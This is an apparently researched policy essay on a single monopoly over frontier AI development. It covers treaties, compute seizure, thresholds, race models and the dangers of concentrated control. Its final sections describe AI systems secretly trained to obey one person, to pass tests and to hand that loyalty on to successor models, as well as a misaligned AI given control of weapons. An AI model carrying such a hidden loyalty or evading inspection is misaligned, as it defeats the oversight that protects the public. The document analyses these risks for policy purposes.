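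MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build versions it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would move on to more capable models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its scientists would work in isolation from the internet, promise not to do similar work after leaving, and face prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines.

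Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model like GPT-4 is safe, so MAGIC might stay at its first stage for many years. Supporters of a long pause would be content with that, but governments that joined for the benefits might not be. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how to persuade governments to sign.

### A government that takes the chips

One country could act without waiting for a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government might do so under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the government compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government claimed enough of the country's AI compute, no private developer could train a frontier model, although shareholders would still own the companies.

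A government that seized 99% of the world's AI compute would leave enough for several large training runs. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that the world had the equivalent of about 14 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1% would equal about 140,000. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, if each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so the remaining chips could support four such runs at once. The seizure would still slow rivals a great deal, because those chips would belong to many different owners and a developer also needs compute for experiments. To exclude rivals completely, the government would also have to restrict what people did with the last 1%.

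Taking the chips would also cut off the customers who use them, since most AI compute runs existing models. The American government can take chips in the United States more easily than those in China or the Gulf.

The law is uncertain too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit all this, but its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

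Outright nationalisation would be harder still. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers it very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet fierce opposition in court and in Congress. Executives and millions of voters hold much of their wealth in company shares. The government also has little recent experience of running anything like an AI laboratory.

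### An alliance that absorbs the companies

Belfield explores a slower route, a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. It would grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on funding and a site, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies have already bought the current one.
2. They build a data centre and train one frontier model, with thorough safety testing and protection against foreign spies.
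3. If that works, they do it again on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, every year or two.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers join the project or settle for smaller models.
5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with adversaries such as China.

In phase four, the partnership would gain its monopoly without banning anyone. After finishing a training run, it would pass its chips to licensed companies and move on to newer chips, so everyone else would always be a generation behind. Companies could still make money by selling services based on the partnership's models, which might make them easier to recruit.

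Belfield compares the allied project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States leads. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, and the allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a purely national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and he describes the question as unsettled.

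The allies control the key suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But the partnership could not create a monopoly just by buying everything Nvidia makes, because Google designs most of its own chips. It would also have to tell TSMC to stop making Google's chips.

The plan also assumes that frontier training runs will keep growing. Belfield thought that runs of 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030, in data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He writes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

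### Merging the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory could also merge by agreement, but competition law is an obstacle. American regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. A market split equally among three companies scores about 3,300. If two of them merged, the score would rise to about 5,600, and if all three did, it would reach the maximum of 10,000. Under guidelines from 2023, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the score above 1,800.

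The companies could reply that competition itself is the danger, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would put the public at risk. The Court said that anyone who wanted an exemption for a particular industry should ask Congress. The case concerned an agreement between separate engineers, but a court would probably reject the same defence from companies that wanted to merge. American regulators could choose not to sue, but foreign regulators might still object, as the European Commission did in 2001 when it blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that the US government had accepted.

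In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to a voluntary merger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise directly addresses the problem in the race models by removing a competitor at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI wasn't. The promise works best when one developer is clearly ahead. If two companies are weeks apart and each expects to finish first, neither has a reason to give way, and a third company that never made the promise can keep racing.

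### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered a monopoly of this kind before. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, known as the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations.

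The authority would have owned or controlled all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment, as Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes. Los Alamos National Laboratory also lists thorium mines. Countries would have kept the work that the committee considered harmless, according to TIME's *Faces to the Sun*.

The committee had considered leaving the industry in national hands and sending inspectors, but it thought this would prolong rivalry between countries. Every country would have uranium plants that it could turn to making bombs, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. If only the authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. An authority that did its own research would also attract better scientists than one that only inspected. MAGIC's threshold follows the same logic, since any large training run elsewhere would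 break the rules and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

Baruch added a demand for "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of countries that broke the agreement, as quoted in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from Australia's foreign minister. He wanted no country to be able to veto this punishment. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

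The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, proposing that atomic weapons be banned and existing ones destroyed first. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A better offer might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

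A treaty on AI could meet the same difficulty, because American companies have the best models and would keep them while other countries gave up building their own. Some of the 1946 plan's safeguards would also work less well for AI. The committee wanted to spread the authority's plants over many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its soil. But a country that seized a data centre could copy the finished model within hours. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

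#### A treaty that grows into a project

Countries might accept a limit on training more readily than a joint laboratory, and the limit could come first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model. The cap would stay fixed for a set period while a new international organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise it. Members could then raise the cap for everybody or allow only a shared project to exceed it. The second choice would create a monopoly, even though the rules had at first treated all developers alike. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the opposite outcome, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

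Leaving such a treaty would be easy. Finke assumes that members would obey mainly to protect their reputations, and recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A country that left a joint project would be in an even stronger position, because its scientists would have spent years working in the world's best laboratory.

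### What politicians want in late 2026

Public ownership of AI companies is now an ordinary political topic in the United States, but most proposals would not create a monopoly. In June President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund. Anthropic had stayed out of the plan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Trump was still undecided on October 1, when *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quoted him telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that".

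A government with a small stake in each AI company would profit from AI but couldn't stop the race between them. If it had a controlling stake in all of them, it could order them to slow down, and it would gain nothing from one overtaking another.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies entirely and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people should not own. After readers mistook this for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. His main concern is who holds power over people's jobs and freedom. A government could also nationalise the companies without merging them, and so own several laboratories that compete.

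The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes the whole idea and points out that major new technologies regularly lead to calls for central control in the name of safety or security.

No government appears to have proposed putting all its frontier developers into one project, let alone creating a single project for the world. The nearest thing to an official proposal came in 2024, when, as Hastings-Woodhouse reports, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would centralise AI to speed up its development. Trump's Genesis Mission, which his November 2025 order also compared to the Manhattan Project, connects the government's data and supercomputers for scientific research but leaves the AI companies separate.

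### Why chips are easier to control than software

A controller that came to power by one of these routes would start with the chips, which are physical and easy to count. A chip's owner can also disconnect an unwelcome customer, whereas the inventor of an algorithm can't take it back once it is published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

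Belfield compares the suppliers of AI chips with the makers of equipment that countries control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Each type of this equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

Some of the enforcement could be built into future chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips can connect to each other, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. Belfield describes chips that would start a big training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Both ideas need more research, and neither would affect the millions of chips that customers already have.

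### A threshold that stops working

A compute threshold excludes rivals only while dangerous capabilities need more compute than the threshold allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the threshold is 10^24. At that rate, efficiency would improve a hundredfold, enough to bring the capability down to the threshold, in ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

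| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | H100 chips needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 2.6 | 10^24 | 320 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

Inspectors can find a data centre with 32,000 chips, but 320 would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre, and four would fit in a single computer. At $2 per chip per hour, the run with 320 chips would cost about $1.4 million.

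Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 had required companies to notify the government of training runs above that level. A controller that banned only larger runs would have allowed most of those models.

Kaplan also writes that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer runs many experiments to find the efficient method it finally uses, so a limit on the total number of chips a company may hold could hinder rivals more than a limit on any single training run. It would not stop a rival from using a method that someone else had published.

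Efficiency may not keep improving sixfold a year. Researchers achieved those gains while their companies were spending billions of dollars on experiments that a monopoly would forbid everyone else to run. Some of the improvements may help only very large models. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the threshold would last 4.2 years.

These figures determine how much time a monopoly could provide. The best common rule in Gan's model takes almost six years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, keeping the capability that now requires 10^26 operations from rivals for that long would require a threshold 30,000 times lower, at about 3 × 10^21 operations. One H100 can perform that many in a little over three months. If the controller could slow the improvement to a factor of two a year, it could set the threshold at 2 × 10^24 operations. The controller would therefore have a strong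 reason to restrict research and publication as well as chips.

### Other ways around the controller

#### Learning from a model's answers

A developer can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train six smaller models, which became much better at mathematics. Distillation takes very little compute. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on ten billion fragments of text needs about 2 × 10^21 operations, one five-hundredth of MAGIC's threshold.

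A developer who wants to copy the controller's models by distillation needs a pretrained model to start from, but anyone can download one. American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. A controller could make copying harder by watching for suspicious customers and hiding its models' reasoning. It could stop copying altogether only by refusing to let outsiders use its best models, which would deprive the public of most of the benefit.

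#### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. Copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take a little over two hours on an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone foreign intelligence agencies.

A single laboratory would be easier to guard than five, but it would also be a more valuable target. Belfield says protection against foreign agencies might involve windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, and investigations of employees' finances and private lives. He expects such rules to slow research and drive staff away. They might still fail to stop an insider like Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who gave the Soviet Union some of the project's most important secrets.

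MAGIC's own research would create a further risk. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if MAGIC found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to a much larger one. Publishing safety research could therefore be dangerous, so they want MAGIC to vet it before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

#### Training in many places

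A developer training a model in secret could divide its chips among many buildings. If it spread 32,000 chips over a hundred sites, each site would have 320 chips and use about a third of a megawatt, roughly as much as a large supermarket. The sites would have to exchange data over the internet, which slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. A company in a commercial race would dislike that delay, but a government with no legal alternative might accept it.

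The same developer could also divide the work over time, by stopping each run just below the limit and starting another from where it left off. The controller would therefore have to add up all the compute that had gone into a model, including work by previous owners. Reinforcement learning makes this total harder to calculate, because a model spends much of that stage answering problems. An inspector who can see only how busy the chips are may mistake this for a company serving its customers. So a controller with authority over training alone would soon need to monitor inference too.

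#### Models that people already have

A controller could order cloud companies to stop offering Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models, but people with private copies could keep improving them with small amounts of compute. A monopoly that began in December 2026 could at best stop outsiders from getting much further than they already were.

### What the controller would have to do

At first, enforcement would affect few people, and most businesses would never be inspected. The controller would need to know where the large clusters were, inspect a few hundred data centres and question a small number of companies.

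The controller would then have to lower the threshold every year. At the sixfold rate, inspectors would reach universities and medium-sized companies in about three years, and small offices in five. Chips also get faster and cheaper, which would bring those dates forward. The controller would need a record of every powerful chip, including those sold second-hand, and would have to check what the chips were doing. Weather forecasters and drug companies, which also use large computers, would have to prove that they were not training AI.

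The controller could slow the spread of ideas by hiring most of the leading researchers, forbidding them to work elsewhere and classifying their results. But outside mathematicians and students could rediscover many of the same methods, so the controller would also need power over what people may study and publish. If a country refused to join, the controller could use only export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force.

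How much of this the controller would have to do depends on how long it needed the monopoly. If it expected to make advanced AI safe within two or three years, inspecting large data centres and guarding its own secrets might be enough. If it needed ten years, it would have to watch almost everyone who owned a good computer. To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone. At the present rate of improvement, a controller could respect that limit for perhaps four or five years before it had to either monitor small-scale computing or give up its monopoly.

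## Would a single national project calm or intensify the race between countries?

Most plans for a monopoly cover only one country, because no government can merge another country's companies. A single American project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China, which other countries might later join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, though few of them could afford a frontier model today.

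Some people expect a single national project to calm the race with China, because a stronger leader can wait without losing its lead. Others expect it to alarm China and make both countries hurry.

### Buying time with a longer lead

A country can stop for a year of safety research without falling behind if it is two years ahead, but not if it is one month ahead. If the United States pooled its companies' chips, it might advance faster at first, build a longer lead, and then use that lead to slow down at the dangerous stage, which Forethought places between human-level AI and superintelligence. Forethought admits that the argument sounds paradoxical, since it recommends speeding up now to race less later.

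The benefit of pooling compute depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed. If so, three equal companies that merged would work about 73% faster than each did alone. They would need about eight months to gain six months on a rival that kept to its old pace.

The table uses invented figures to show what could happen next. It starts with a twelve-month lead, which pooling extends by six months, and assumes the government will use some fraction of its lead to slow down.

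| Situation | Lead (months) | Share of lead spent | Time gained for safety (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 12 | half | 6 |
| Merger, and the rival does nothing | 18 | half | 9 |
| Merger, and the rival speeds up by 3 months | 15 | half | 7.5 |
| Merger, and the rival speeds up by 6 months | 12 | half | 6 |
| The same, and bureaucracy costs the project 3 months | 9 | half | 4.5 |
| Merger, the rival speeds up by 3 months, and the government is less willing to pause | 15 | a third | 5 |

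A starting lead of twelve months is generous, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind.

China could speed up by merging its own developers, and it might do this faster than the United States. It could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off their chip supply. A US merger would also give China more reason to steal the newest model, which could wipe out most of the American lead at once. The US project might also be slower than separate companies, because large government programmes tend to be bureaucratic and fewer teams would be trying different ideas.

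In the last row of the table, the merger lengthens the lead but leaves less time for safety. A government that had founded the project to beat China would struggle to explain to voters why it had stopped. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race with China.

### How long a leader could wait

Gan calculates how long a country could stop before its rival caught up. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and also by picking up what the leader has discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. The wider the gap, the more there is to pick up. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs more than six months to catch up. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

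catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the two are equal, a six-month lead allows a pause of 8.3 months. If diffusion supplies four times as much, it allows 12 months.

Gan's full model is calibrated to a 12-month catch-up time, taken from the AI Futures Project. This implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured the real share. The model also starts from the 75% risk in Gan's earlier work, so the results below are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a catastrophe.

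| Situation | Leader's longest pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | none | 80% |
| The leader pauses for as long as it can | 12 months | 29% |
| The same, with the follower's own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| The same, with diffusion half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

Chip controls could slow the follower's research, and better security could slow the spread of the leader's advances. A government could impose both without merging any companies. If a merger provoked a follower six months behind into matching the leader's compute, the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

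A national monopoly also couldn't go as slowly as a worldwide one. Gan's common rule took almost six years, but at that pace the follower would overtake after about 14 months. The slowest steady pace that keeps the lead leaves a 72% risk of catastrophe, most of it from the follower. A rule that slows the leader just enough to cap its monthly risk raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down most near the end, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems.

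All these figures assume that the danger ends once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can then stop the other. If the follower carries on to the end, the 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. A long lead therefore reduces the risk far more if the leader can eventually impose its control on the follower, which would bring it close to a worldwide monopoly. Even without such control, the 94% would fall to 47% if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety findings. A national project would have to share its methods for making AI safe while guarding its methods for making AI more capable, and the two are not always easy to separate.

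### When the follower gambles

The follower in these simulations keeps to a fixed plan, but a real government would respond to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state in the model can improve its chance of winning by deploying a more powerful version of the technology, but this also raises the risk of a disaster that neither state would escape.

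A lead makes the race safer if hostility is moderate, or if the follower is too weak to win even by cutting corners. But a capable and very hostile follower can still win, though only by taking a risk it wouldn't need to take if it were level with the leader. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cheating. A merger that put China slightly further behind could therefore be more dangerous than an even race or an overwhelming lead.

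Safety research can also increase the total risk in the model, because states may deploy a more powerful version of a technology once it becomes somewhat safer. This is more likely when hostility is low, since states were previously holding back from the riskiest versions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how a lead can change each side's choice. In an illustrative case, each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe, which lowers its chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −1, and the outcome of the race is moderately uncertain.

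- If the states are level, each expects 0.50 when both pause. A state that broke away and raced would expect 0.48, so a joint pause is stable. A joint race is stable too, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If one state has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause whatever the other does. The weaker state expects 0.20 from pausing and 0.24 from racing, so it races. It wins 35% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 5%.

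A strong lead is thus better than a joint race, which carries a 15% risk, but worse than the joint pause that two equals might have agreed on. The weaker state would pause as well only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 1.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. Even two equals would race if they thought a catastrophe was less than about three quarters as bad as a win is good. Roussel and colleagues find that states are generally most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

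Secrecy could raise or lower the risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if the gap is wide but drastically cut safety if it is narrow. On balance, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. A secret national project would therefore add danger in most races, but might reduce it in the winner-takes-all race that its supporters usually have in mind.

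States can also attack each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but that each does better by sabotaging the other. It also finds that the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" makes this worse, while dangers that threaten both countries could make cooperation possible. One large project would be an obvious target, and damage to it could stop a whole country's progress.

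### The case for winning and the case against racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the United States securing a lead in AI. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian state could use to rule everyone else permanently. He also thought a lead would help with safety, because the United States could give up part of it to do extra work on alignment. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He thought that with that lead, Washington could also set up an international safety regime.

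People who agree with him can add that alignment research may need very capable models, to study and to use as researchers, so slower development might also delay safety work. Their best argument is that if China is going to build superintelligence whatever other countries do, American restraint removes only part of the danger and gives up the chance to shape the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest, even if AGI is coming soon. Solving alignment would address only one of several possible catastrophes. A country could still misuse an obedient system, start a war to stop a rival from finishing first, or gradually hand over its institutions to machines. Governments deal with such problems through laws and treaties, which take time however good the technology is. Racing also makes safety research less useful.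 A test showing that a model is dangerous achieves little if nobody is willing to stop. If progress is twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models.

They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A slight lead may not be enough, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model or attack its data centre. An intelligence explosion might create a much larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

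Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as payoffs to one country:

| The country's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

By their numbers, racing is better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back. Their case therefore depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back. If there were a 20% chance that China would hold back when the United States raced, racing would be worth 1.4 on average, and restraint would be worth more only if it raised that chance above 47%. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, so the 47% is an illustration, but it shows how much influence restraint might need to have. They take no position on what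 a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

They don't think China is certain to race. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American companies and officials largely created the story of such a race. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project and intended to win a race with China could start one.

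Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan for using the lead. He seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, and that the US government would then prioritize safety. They consider a preventive war doubtful, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. A war would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, so there is no guarantee that it would use a lead to improve safety.

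### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

At a summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the official statements, the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails while the talks were going on.

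On November 19, the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China. It had earlier loosened them, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing.

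The talks concern how two rivals can avoid an accident, and each government is keeping its own developers. But for a worldwide monopoly by consent, China would have to give up frontier AI, or both countries would have to trust a joint laboratory with models that either could steal. Washington might be able to offer looser chip controls in return, but the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make it harder for a future controller to cut off the supply.

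The alternative is for one country to get far enough ahead to impose a monopoly on its rival. The rival would have every reason to use theft, sabotage or force before that happened.

Merging a country's AI companies into one project might still help with a more modest agreement, in which two national projects slow down together. A president could pause a single project with one order, and foreign inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch. This would help only if neither government had merged its companies in order to win the race.

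## What are the dangers of concentrated control, and can they be contained?

The fourth premise of the case for a monopoly is that sole control creates smaller dangers than it removes. That is hard to guarantee, because few people can resist a controller that nobody can overtake. For example, a president who could pause a national AI project with one order could also redirect it to another purpose that way.

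### Taking power without accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs other people's help. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The commandos who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even an established dictator needs people to guard prisons and collect taxes.

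Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such systems could help a small group, or even one person, in several ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each 90% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, there is only a 12% chance that all of them will. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all decide the same way.
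- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project could train a system to pass every test and still obey that person when the time came. An army might then buy it in good faith. If the system helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** Senior people in a project or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use them to gain power gradually until a coup was possible.

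*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses how power might be seized. Plotters might take over an existing army, or a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces. An elected leader might also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which could be hard to recognise as a coup because many of the steps might be legal.

Plotters could attempt any of this in a country with several AI companies, but a monopoly would make it easier. If there are three frontier developers, a plotter in one has to worry that the other two's systems might detect the plot or defend the army's networks. Forethought adds that a single project would probably be closer to the government, because the president has limited time and would give one project more attention than each of several. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project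 and the state would become less independent of each other.

Cotra describes how a company with a lead of a few months could reach this position if AI was by then rapidly improving itself. The police and army might come to depend on its systems, which could be loyal to the chief executive. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military. A legal monopoly would give its controller a similar advantage from the start and make it illegal for anyone to catch up.

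To seize power, a private company would still have to turn its software into physical force. It would need factories to make weapons, and an army could cut the power to its data centres. A head of government would face fewer obstacles, because the army already takes orders from the government. The greater danger in a national project is therefore probably the person it reports to.

A coup would also make a misaligned AI more dangerous, because the plotters would have to give it control of weapons and remove many of the people who might notice that it was pursuing its own aims.

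### When everyone else falls behind

A controller could weaken everyone else without intending to. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell their best products soon and cheaply, since customers can go elsewhere. A single project has no such reason, so Forethought expects people outside it to have worse access to advanced AI. Ordinary monopoly pricing would have some of this effect. In the textbook case of a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist that charges everyone the same price sells half as much as competing firms would if they sold at cost.

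The controller might also sell only weaker versions of its models, to stop outsiders from distilling the best ones. This would have the benefit of keeping the best models away from criminals too.

Everyone who has to deal with the controller would be at a disadvantage. Cotra compares AI to the cars police need to catch criminals in cars. She expects people to need AI to repair software before attackers break into it, detect fraud and filter out propaganda. A newspaper investigating the controller, or a foreign government negotiating with it, would have an old model while the controller used its newest. The wider the gap grew, the less able they would be to demand better access.

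### Faults that nobody outside can find

An AI model with a well-hidden secret loyalty would behave normally whenever it recognised a test. Looking for such a loyalty takes rare skills and may also require the model's weights, records of its training and enough compute to run experiments. Under a monopoly, most people with these skills would work for the controller or depend on it for access.

Inspectors may also need AI to check AI, because a large AI workforce could produce more records in a day than a human team could read in a lifetime. If the controller owned the only system capable of checking them, a secret loyalty could affect both the AI workers and the AI inspector. Cotra warns that people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect themselves from it.

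An accidental fault could spread just as widely. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Computers that didn't use CrowdStrike's software kept working. If one AI model ran most of the world's hospitals, banks and power grids, a fault in it could disable most of them.

A monopoly also depends on one organisation's judgement. If several developers exist and one is too cautious, it soon sees others release similar models without harm. A lone controller that withheld a safe model might never discover its mistake, and patients could go without medicines that the model would have helped to find. But having several developers does not protect against one that is overconfident. When a mistake could not be undone, one careful controller may be safer than five developers, because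 the boldest of the five can release a dangerous model even if the other four would withhold it.

### Guarding one target

Concentration has a clearer advantage in security. If five projects each had a 10% chance of having their model stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. With one project it would be 10% if thieves tried no harder, but they probably would. Forethought expects them to start earlier too, perhaps before the project's defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

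Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing the model than it would to stop China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal it. It also sees no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several companies, by supplying the security itself or requiring it as a condition of doing business. The security argument for a merger is therefore strongest if governments have too few experts to guard more than one site.

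The theft of a model would also matter more under a monopoly, because the thief might get a model that only the monopoly could match and become its only rival. With five evenly matched companies, a model stolen from one of them would be only slightly better than the models other people had.

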